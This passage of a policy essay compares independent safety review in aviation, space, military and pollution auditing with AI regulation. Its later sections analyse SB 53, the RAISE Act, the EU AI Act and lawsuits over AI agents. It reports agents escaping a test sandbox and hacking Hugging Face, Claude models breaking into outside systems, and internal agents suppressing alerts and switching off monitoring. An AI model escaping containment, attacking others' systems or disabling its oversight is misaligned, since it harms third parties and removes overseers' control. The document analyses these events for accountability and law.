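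In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure described how Boeing presented these changes. At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes, if they emphasised that it was new, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". In March 2016, the two most senior managers on the MAX programme approved a redesign that made MCAS stronger. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

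The US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2020) published a timeline of what the FAA was told. According to Insurance Journal (2020), Boeing mentioned MCAS at meetings in 2012 and 2013 but focused on the engines and other differences. AINonline's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) adds that Boeing did not submit certification documents on the later changes, including MCAS's greater power to lower the nose. Courthouse News reported that FAA staff who took part in the test flights had heard about the changes, but the agency's certification engineers and the people who decided on pilot training told the inspector general that they had not.

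Boeing is to blame for not telling the officials who needed to know. But the FAA also had a problem like the structural secrecy at NASA, because the part of the agency that made the decision didn't have information that another part had.

### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of every airliner. US law lets it delegate some of this work, so certain Boeing employees, called *authorised representatives*, decided on the FAA's behalf whether parts of the MAX met its rules. Boeing still managed them and paid their salaries.

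An authorised representative agreed to the 2013 plan to play down MCAS. In 2015 one asked whether the software was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures". In 2016 one raised concerns about repeated MCAS activation and the effect of faulty sensor data. These problems brought down both aircraft. Boeing colleagues did not properly address the concerns, and the representative did not pass them on to the FAA.

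The House committee documented four instances in which Boeing employees acting as FAA representatives on the MAX programme failed to represent the FAA's interests. One concerned the faulty AOA Disagree alert. The committee accepted that not all of the instances broke FAA rules. This is arguably worse for the FAA, because it means a representative could follow the rules and still not report a serious safety concern to the agency.

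A 2016 Boeing survey may help explain the representatives' silence. Of those who responded, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. These are bad results for people who are supposed to be doing a regulator's job, even though people who feel pressure may be more likely to answer such a survey and it doesn't show that anyone changed a finding.

After the MAX first flew in 2016, Boeing gave its chief project engineer, Michael Teal, restricted stock options to thank him for keeping to the schedule. Teal was one of the two managers who approved the stronger MCAS that March. There is no evidence that the reward affected his judgement, but a company shouldn't reward engineers for keeping to the schedule if it wants them to delay an unsafe aircraft.

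### A process that everyone followed

In *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, the DOT Office of Inspector General concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. Yet the FAA had significantly misunderstood MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software, and did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of it until after the aircraft's first crash. FAA guidance also dealt poorly with new technology in existing aircraft models.

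The committee's Democratic majority blamed "regulatory capture", meaning the FAA had come to serve the industry it regulated. In Air Freight News' *Ranking members Graves & Graves statement on the DOT Inspector General's* (2020), two senior Republicans stressed that the FAA had followed its process and that the assumptions behind it needed to be re-examined. Boeing replied that it had learned "many hard lessons", according to Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020). The two political accounts are compatible, because the process let Boeing decide how much attention to draw to MCAS.

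The design of MCAS is a poor example of a knowing breach of legal safety requirements, because the FAA had certified the aircraft. The design did go against Boeing's own guideline that MCAS should "not have any objectionable interaction with the piloting of the airplane". Prosecutors had a better case over what Boeing employees told the FAA.

In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about the stronger MCAS. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing paid about $2.5 billion, mostly to airlines and victims' families, and improved its compliance programme. They also accepted that senior managers had not facilitated the deception. In 2022 a jury acquitted one of the pilots, Mark Forkner, of fraud.

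Two days before the agreement was due to expire in January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. Prosecutors later decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected that deal in December 2024, partly because of how the government would select Boeing's independent monitor. In May 2025, prosecutors agreed not to pursue the case if Boeing spent $1.1 billion on fines, compensation and safety and hired a compliance consultant in place of the monitor. In November, O'Connor dismissed the charge, although he thought the deal was not in the public interest. The dismissal left Boeing without a conviction, so its own admission is the strongest evidence of what its employees knew.

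### What the 2020 law changed

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It kept delegated certification but tried to make the representatives more independent. The FAA now approves new representatives and assigns advisers they can talk to directly. A manager who interferes with their work for the FAA can face a penalty. The act also requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of any system that can move the controls without a pilot's command.

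Boeing still pays the representatives. The act also required a panel of outside experts to review delegation. The panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised how the representatives were managed, which left fewer opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and layoff decisions.

The FAA has also used *technical advisory boards*, groups of experts who give a project a second look. Their tasks include checking that the right FAA offices took part in certification, according to a guide by Union College. This check could catch a change that only the flight-test staff knew about. The FAA set up one such board when it recertified the MAX and another for the Boeing 777X.

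In February 2021 the inspector general found that the FAA still lacked thorough oversight of Boeing's representatives and was short of engineering resources, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021). New rules don't give the FAA more engineers. Peter DeFazio, chair of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, urged the FAA to implement the act "without delay" in a committee statement (2021).

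### Technical authorities at NASA and in the British military

An organisation can also separate the people who make technical judgements from the people who have to meet the deadline. The board that investigated the loss of the shuttle Columbia proposed this for NASA in 2003. Under its plan, an independent technical authority would be responsible for the technical requirements, be the only body allowed to waive them, decide which events counted as anomalies, and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

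The board was trying to fix most of the five parts at once. Before Challenger, NASA's safety staff had no funding or authority of their own.

NASA adopted a weaker version of what the board had wanted. It first gave the authority to its chief engineer, who appointed specialists to exercise it, and then moved much of it to the directors of its research and flight centres. Engineers and safety officers with technical authority now report through a chain separate from the programme's, and they have to agree before a programme accepts a remaining risk to safety. If they disagree with the programme manager, they can appeal to a higher level. But NASA's rules allow the manager to proceed in the meantime, at the programme's risk, as long as the next level of the technical authority knows about it.

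NASA tested its new arrangements in June 2006. The chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam could still break off parts of its fuel tank. NASA's Administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch anyway. Scolese and O'Connor didn't appeal, since the crew could take refuge on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery returned safely, which doesn't prove that Griffin was right. But unlike the head of the shuttle programme in 1986, who never heard the engineers' objection, Griffin heard the case against launching, gave his reasons and took responsibility.

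Britain went further after Charles Haddon-Cave's review of the Nimrod fire. The leader of the Nimrod project team had been responsible for the aircraft's airworthiness while under pressure to save money. Haddon-Cave made independence one of his four principles for reform and called for a new military airworthiness regulator. The Ministry of Defence created the Military Aviation Authority in April 2010. The authority writes the rules on releases, assesses new designs, audits the organisations that fly and maintain aircraft, and can restrict or withdraw their approvals. In 2015 it became part of the Defence Safety Authority, alongside the ministry's other safety regulators.

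The Military Aviation Authority is separate from the squadrons and procurement teams, but it is part of the ministry. The same Secretary of State is ultimately responsible for the regulator, the aircraft and the operations that need them. The authority's separation is probably enough to stop project leaders from approving their own shortcuts, but it offers less protection if ministers themselves badly want an aircraft in service. It is hard to tell from accident figures whether the change worked, because fatal military crashes are rare and the fleet has changed a great deal since 2010.

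### The Gujarat audit experiment

The evidence so far comes from single cases, where many things differed at once. The one good experiment on making reviewers independent concerns factory pollution.

Since 1996, heavily polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose its auditor and paid the fee. The formal safeguards were strong. An auditor could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certification for an inaccurate report. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

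Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year trial that they ran with the state's pollution regulator. It covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
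- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees, so a harsh report cost the auditor nothing.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits "backchecks".
- In the second year, accurate auditors earned more. The best half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the worst quarter 35,000.

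Near the end of the trial, the researchers also had the colleges check some plants still under the old system. Auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the colleges found 59% over it. Auditors had put 73% of plants just below the limit, in the top quarter of the permitted range, but the colleges found only 19% there. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

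The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal under the new one. The improvement therefore came from changing the auditors' incentives rather than from finding more honest auditors.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average (95% confidence interval roughly 0.02 to 0.41). Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. This result is less certain than the one on reporting, because a few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the reduction. The estimate drops to 0.11 when the researchers cap the top 1% of readings.

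The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 points from 57%, which could easily be chance. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities in over 70% of cases. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, it did so in under 10%. The worst polluters therefore had reason to clean up once the regulator could see what they were doing, but plants slightly over the limit did not.

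The trial can't show which of the four changes produced the results, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers did not assign that timing at random. They also warn that the people doing the backchecks might eventually collude with auditors. The changes cost about $1,300 per plant, and a very tentative estimate puts the benefits at $7,300.

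### Auditing AI developers

The main lesson from Gujarat probably applies to AI. An auditor who depends on a company for the next contract has a reason to please it. Gujarat's old safeguards, auditor rotation and the threat of losing certification, did little to stop this. If a law requires audits of AI developers, legislators should therefore care at least as much about who picks and pays the auditor as about the auditor's qualifications. Barkett and colleagues similarly recommend that AI evaluators get their funding from someone other than the companies they evaluate and be free to publish their own findings.

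Measurement is much harder for AI than for pollution. Pollution limits are numerical, and two competent teams measuring emissions with the same equipment should get similar results. Researchers don't have an equally good instrument for measuring whether an AI model could help someone make a weapon or would deceive its testers. If two evaluators disagree about that, a backcheck can't easily show whether one was dishonest or they just used different methods. Backchecks would work better for simpler questions, such as whether the developer ran the tests it promised, reported all the attempts, and released the same model it had tested.

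There are also very few frontier developers. If backcheckers choose audits at random with a 20% chance each, an auditor who falsifies $n$ of them faces at least one check with probability

$$1 - 0.8^n.$$

If a second team rechecks each audit with a probability of 20%, the chance that at least one of an auditor's audits is rechecked is 89% for ten audits, but only 20% for one. An AI auditor may do only one or two large audits a year, so the second team would have to check nearly all of them. Random assignment is also difficult if only a handful of firms can do the work and each needs months to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complicated audits, such as those of company accounts. An evaluator embedded in an AI company could learn its systems faster, but might also come to think like its staff.

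Finally, someone has to act on the audit results. The Gujarat regulator had disconnected the utilities of about one plant in ten in the year before the study. An honest audit of an AI model may change little if the developer can disagree with it and release the model anyway.

### Outsiders who know less

Many engineers doubt that outsiders can judge a system as well as the people who built it. Barkett and colleagues argue that expertise on frontier AI comes from building it, and that each year of progress widens the gap between the companies and everyone else. The FAA's shortage of engineers shows that even an old and wealthy regulator can fall behind.

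The MCAS case suggests that regulators often lack information more than expertise. Anyone with basic engineering training can ask what happens if a single sensor fails, and one of Boeing's own representatives did. The FAA's certification engineers didn't know the stronger version of MCAS existed, so they were in a poor position to ask about it. FAA specialists had enough expertise to object to the MAX's rudder cable and the 787's lightning protection, but their managers overruled them.

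An outsider can also make the company explain itself and refuse to approve the release until the explanation makes sense. This takes less expertise than finding the fault unaided. It works less well for AI, because even the developer may be unable to explain why a model behaves as it does. A sensible response is to give internal experts a protected way to report to an outside body, since they know things an outsider wouldn't think to ask about.

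### Captured regulators

Putting a regulator in charge of the gate may not solve the problem, because regulators come under pressure too. In a draft survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff, 49% of respondents did not believe that safety concerns would be addressed, 43% thought the FAA delegated too much to industry, and 34% gave fear of retribution as a reason for not reporting safety issues. The survey measures only what employees believe, but the cases in which managers overruled their own experts support those beliefs.

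This is a strong argument against relying on a regulator alone, but a much weaker one for leaving decisions to the company, which faces all the same pressures and also profits from the release. A better remedy is several bodies that answer to different authorities. Outsiders learned about the FAA's failures because the inspector general and Congress had their own powers to get documents and did not answer to the FAA's managers. But this came only after 346 people had died, so such bodies also need access before a release.

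### When everyone relies on someone else

Adding reviewers can also make each of them less careful. Suppose that one careful reviewer misses 20% of serious faults. Two reviewers who are equally careful and work independently would both miss only

$$0.2 \times 0.2 = 4\%.$$

If two reviewers each relax because the other is there, and each misses half the faults, together they would miss $0.5 \times 0.5 = 25\%$, more than one careful reviewer would miss alone.

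In the Nimrod safety case, the manufacturer, the project team and the independent adviser could each assume that someone else had dealt with the open hazards. Two reviewers may also make the same mistake because they work from the same summary, in which case the second review adds almost nothing.

Managers can reduce this risk by giving each reviewer a question that nobody else will answer, along with the raw evidence. At the bus company, an outside engineer could be responsible for deciding whether the brake test was valid, and would need the measurements from all the runs. The operations director could rely on the engineer's answer about the test, but she would still decide whether to open the service and be responsible for that decision.

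## Binding safety rules for AI developers and the alleged breaches

The main laws on frontier AI set no measurable limit on how dangerous a model may be, unlike a bus operating permit that specifies a required stopping distance. They mostly require developers to write down how they will control severe risks and then do what they wrote. Whether a company has broken the law can therefore depend on the wording of its own document.

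### Four laws

California's SB 53 has bound developers since 1 January 2026. It covers *frontier models*, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a developer must:

- publish a frontier framework, which explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and comply with it
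- publish a report with each new model it deploys, summarising its risk assessments and their results
- regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally
- report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it
- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about following its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith

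A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model evading its developer's control. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

A company can normally waive a rule it made for itself, but once the rule is in its frontier framework, breaking it breaks state law. The company still chooses what to promise, so it can leave itself fewer rules to breach by promising less. Tyler Johnston, the founder of a watchdog called the Midas Project, said in an interview for Forlini (2026), *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are."

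The company can also change the commitments in its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This seems to let it relax a safeguard just before a release and explain the change afterwards, which is a serious weakness in a release gate.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody can have broken it yet. It copies much of SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The 72 hours start when the developer either decides that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe so. General Motors spent years without deciding that its ignition switch was a safety defect, but under a rule like this, its time to report would have started once it knew enough to reasonably believe that it was.

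The New York State Legislature's act also forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. This duty clearly applies during training, but the details the act lists for the statement concern ownership and contacts, not safety. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the replacement has no such ban. The replacement also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

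Illinois has passed SB 315, which adds annual audits from 2028. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI supported the laws in both New York and Illinois. However, annual audits are not timed to model releases. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September, so an annual audit could easily come after both.

In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes once training has used more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers must test these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering. A voluntary code of practice describes these duties in more detail, and providers that sign it can rely on it to show compliance. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer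 of the Claude models, have signed it, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

The maximum fine for breaking these duties is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can impose it for an intentional or a negligent breach, so it doesn't have to prove that anyone knew of the breach. The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains.

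The laws differ most in what they require before a release:

| Law | Training and testing | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Whatever the framework promises, honest public statements, and reports of a few kinds of incident | The same, plus regular summaries to the state | A public report on each new model |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | As in California, plus the disclosure statement | As in California, plus the disclosure statement | As in California, plus the disclosure statement |
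| Article 55 of the AI Act | Disputed | Disputed if the model is not on the market | All duties apply |

The Illinois audits are not in the table because they recur every year, whatever stage a model has reached.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. It ran them as *agents*, meaning that each could carry out a long series of actions on its own. It switched off the filters that normally stop the models from attacking computer systems, because a test with the filters on would have underestimated what the models could do. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated test environment.

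Instead, hundreds of them reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack without help, days before OpenAI connected it with its own test. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

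On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during security tests. A European Commission official said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about the incidents before making them public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026).

OpenAI later called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and promised better controls on agents, more isolated test environments and more spending on monitoring, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

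### Models that nobody has released

At least one of the models in the attack was not yet on sale. Many safety laws take effect when a product reaches customers, because that is usually when it can first hurt them. But a model that can get onto the internet from a laboratory can hurt people before it goes on sale.

KQED reported that SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to tell California about the attack, because the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. That limit applies to three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in the statute. The fourth, which requires no injury, is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It excludes deception during an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour.

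KQED also wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. This is doubtful, because OpenAI designed the test to bring out hacking, which is different from deceiving OpenAI. Even if the exclusion doesn't apply, a duty to report would require showing that the agents deceived the company, rather than merely going unnoticed, and that they made a catastrophe materially more likely. OpenAI therefore probably had no duty to report the attack. Politico took the same view, according to The Next Web.

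On 21 August OpenAI asked California to close the gap by extending SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The Next Web notes that OpenAI had not supported SB 53 until the governor signed it, and that the request came in the last days of the legislative session. Even if the request is partly public relations, it is useful for a developer to say publicly that a model can be dangerous before release. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, often a critic of OpenAI, welcomed it for roughly that reason.

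Some of SB 53's requirements cover unreleased models. A developer's framework must describe how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers, and how it reviews safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company. SB 53 requires the developer to do what its framework promises, but doesn't require that the isolation used for tests be adequate. If OpenAI's framework promised a certain level of isolation and OpenAI didn't provide it, that could be a violation even without a release.

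In Europe, the dispute is about whether the AI Act applies at all. The act excludes research, testing and development before a model is "placed on the market", meaning first supplied commercially in the EU. Some lawyers therefore think the act doesn't cover models still in testing. Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, also notes that lawyers contest the act's reach. According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. He said this had happened with Hugging Face.

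The official's reading makes sense as policy, but it doesn't fit the text well. An agent that breaks into a company's servers affects the market, but nobody has supplied it to anyone. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which might help the Commission, though it would be odd to call an unplanned escape a test.

The Commission has two better arguments. First, Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from developing a model as well as from selling it, and the reference to development would have little effect if the duty began only at the sale. Second, OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol as one of the models in the attack. It had previewed GPT-5.6 in June and released it in July. If OpenAI had already put that model on the EU market, it could not easily call the model unreleased, though it might answer that the version in the test, which had no filters, was a different model.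 The Commission's case looks weaker for the more capable model, which OpenAI had not yet released.

### Five allegations

By early December 2026, none of the five main allegations against AI developers clearly had all four elements of a knowing breach.

| Allegation | Binding requirement | Failure | Knowledge | Release or continued use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Binding, but the parties disagree about its meaning | Contested | OpenAI knew the risk rating, but may not have thought it was in breach | Agreed |
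| Missing risk tiers | Binding, but its scope is contested | The tiers are absent, but OpenAI denies a violation | OpenAI wrote the promise and the reports | Agreed |
| California's lawsuit | General law, with no specific standard for testing | Contested | Contested | Contested, since the attack came from a test |
| Lawsuit against five developers | General law | Contested | Strong for the general risk, weak for any specific fault | Agreed for the products on sale |
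| EU inquiry | Contested for unreleased models | Undecided | Little public evidence | Contested |

### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026. In the *system card*, the report a developer publishes with a model, OpenAI treated it as having "High" cyber capability, as a precaution. It was the first model OpenAI had released with that rating. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against misbehaviour by such a model itself, and that OpenAI had released it without them. If so, OpenAI broke SB 53, which required it to follow the framework.

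OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said the safeguards applied only to a model that combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal for a long time without supervision. On this reading, GPT-5.3-Codex didn't need them.

Neither the watchdog nor OpenAI disputes the release or the cyber rating, but they disagree about what the sentence meant. Under the watchdog's reading, OpenAI failed the requirement on the day of release. Under OpenAI's, the company complied only if the model lacked long-range autonomy, so it needed good evidence of that before the release. A company with a sound release gate would add the safeguards if that evidence were weak.

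The rating shows that OpenAI knew the relevant fact about its model, but not that anyone there thought the safeguards were compulsory. An email from before the release asking whether the safeguards applied would be very informative, particularly if the reply mentioned the launch date. OpenAI's interpretation would be more convincing if staff had written it down before the release rather than after a complaint.

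Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it. A frontier framework isn't a contract, and no court has said whether the same principle applies. There is a good case for applying it, because the developer chooses every word, the public relies on those words, and without the principle a vague framework would protect the developer better than a clear one. However, an ambiguity can be an honest mistake, so a finding against OpenAI on this point would not establish that it knew it was in breach.

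### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet SB 53. In it, according to Forlini, OpenAI said it would assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyber offence, weapons ranging from chemical to nuclear, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It would give each risk a tier from one to three, with different safeguards for each tier.

The Midas Project found no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini adds that the cards have no sections matching the four categories. The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI violated the law at least three times in 2026.

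OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed these models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It described the newer framework as an explanation of how its practices fit particular regulations. OpenAI had not ignored the risks altogether, since it gave Astra the older framework's highest cyber rating, "Critical". But the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment of loss of control, the risk that the Hugging Face attack had made famous.

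Unusually, anyone can check this allegation by reading OpenAI's published documents. There are two possible violations. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it didn't do what its framework promised. If it assigned them privately, it may have kept the promise but failed to publish the results, at least in summary, as SB 53 requires. A developer may withhold details to protect security or trade secrets, but it must then describe and justify what it left out, as far as security allows.

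OpenAI's best defence is probably that it covered the same material under other headings. This might work for cyber risk, where readers learn at least as much from a Critical rating as they would from a tier. The defence is much weaker for loss of control if the older framework doesn't cover that risk.

OpenAI wrote both the promise and the system cards, so somebody there presumably knew that the cards had no tiers. But different people may have written the legal framework and the cards, and each group might have assumed that the other had dealt with the tiers. That would be structural secrecy rather than a knowing breach. The excuse would be much weaker for any model released without tiers after 14 September, when Fortune published the allegation along with OpenAI's response.

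As with Daihatsu's crash tests, the alleged failure concerns evidence of safety and does not show that Astra was unsafe. Three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million, a very small sum for a company of its size. No public enforcement action under SB 53 has followed.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses them of "knowingly developing advanced AI models" without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

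The word "knowingly" can be read in two ways here. OpenAI knew that it was developing advanced models and that it had removed some safeguards for testing. For a knowing breach, it would also have had to know that the remaining safeguards were inadequate. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes a similar phrase from the complaint, "the known testing of a dangerous product without oversight", which can be read in the same two ways.

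The state says that before the attack OpenAI was well aware that its models behaved unpredictably and could take deceptive and destructive actions, and that it had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. The state also says that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped the test environment and were misusing other people's resources.

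That last claim leaves open whether people ignored the signs or missed them. Seeing a sign and carrying on would be strong evidence of knowledge, whereas people who missed it didn't know, although they may have been careless. The state makes its allegations "on information and belief", and it apparently can't yet say which happened. An alert that an employee opened before the attack, or a discussion of whether to stop the tests, could settle the question. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later.

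OpenAI may have had earlier warnings. On 20 July it disclosed that it had paused a different unreleased model after that model had also escaped an isolated environment, according to KQED. The state also says that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, as International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports. Whether these incidents served as warnings depends on when OpenAI's staff learned of them. If they knew before the Hugging Face test, they had good reason to doubt the environment meant to contain the agents. If they found out only during the later investigation, the incidents are strong evidence about OpenAI's monitoring but weak evidence about what it knew before the test.

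The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The International Business Times UK rightly points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Nobody can tell how many OpenAI knew about in early July without their dates, or whether 80 is a high rate without the number of tests. The state says it has asked for details and that OpenAI has sent mostly public material and redacted messages.

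#### The legal grounds

The state relies on two old, broad laws. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law covers conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people, and the state argues that the danger of OpenAI's testing outweighs its social value.

SB 53 does not seem to be central to the case. It isn't among the laws cited on the front page of the complaint, and the International Business Times UK's summary of the two claims doesn't mention it. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, which is the penalty under the Unfair Competition Law, not SB 53's $1 million. The state could still rely on SB 53, because the Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff treat a violation of another statute as an unlawful business practice.

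This is a little surprising, because two of the main accusations closely resemble the duties in SB 53. The state says that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public by claiming to test its models in secure environments under close monitoring. However, SB 53 makes an internal policy binding only if it is part of the frontier framework, and its ban on misleading statements covers only statements about catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework. The older law is broader. To show that a practice was fraudulent, the state needs to prove only that the public was likely to be deceived, not that anyone intended to deceive them.

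The state could therefore win without proving a knowing breach. The nuisance claim may require proof that OpenAI knew of the danger. In a case about lead paint, California's courts held the makers liable because they had promoted the paint while knowing it was hazardous. OpenAI certainly knew that a model without filters could be dangerous if it got out, but it will probably say that this was why it tested the models in isolation.

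The $2,500 penalty sounds trivial. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be

$$80 \times 2 \times \$2{,}500 = \$400{,}000.$$

But a court can count each misleading statement separately, so the total penalty can be large for a company that makes many. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of pelvic mesh, calculated largely in this way. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and is seeking a court order to change how the company works. The order could matter more than the money because it might impose the testing standard that SB 53 lacks.

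#### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the state seemed to be singling out the company over a problem that "every major AI lab" had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He said OpenAI had been transparent in trying to understand the problem and would keep working with the Attorney General. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to stronger safeguards, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

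The complaint that OpenAI was singled out is partly fair, since Anthropic's models also attacked outside organisations. But it doesn't help much in arguing that OpenAI was unaware of the problem. If every major laboratory had identified the problem before July, OpenAI had more reason to expect it.

The attack itself fits the four elements poorly. No specific rule set how secure the test environment had to be, and OpenAI apparently thought it was keeping the agents away from outsiders. The accusation of continued operation fits better. After July, OpenAI knew its agents could escape, and the state alleges that it repeatedly continued experiments despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient. OpenAI also paused some of its training, which counts in its favour.

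The state says that OpenAI and others have identified similar attacks since July, but an attack identified in September may have happened in June. To prove the accusation, the state would need to show that OpenAI ran a particular test after July while knowing that a particular weakness remained, and that doing so broke a legal duty.

According to the Associated Press, the complaint also cites OpenAI's report in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. This seems closer to SB 53's fourth kind of incident than the Hugging Face attack does, because it apparently happened outside a test. Whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report it would depend on whether the agents used deception and how much they raised the risk of a catastrophe.

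No court has ruled on any of the state's allegations.

### The lawsuit against five developers

Four days before the state sued, Public Citizen and three lesser-known campaign groups filed their own case in the same court against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the developer xAI. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, the groups seek a court order, not damages. Matthew Platkin, a former New Jersey attorney general, leads their legal team.

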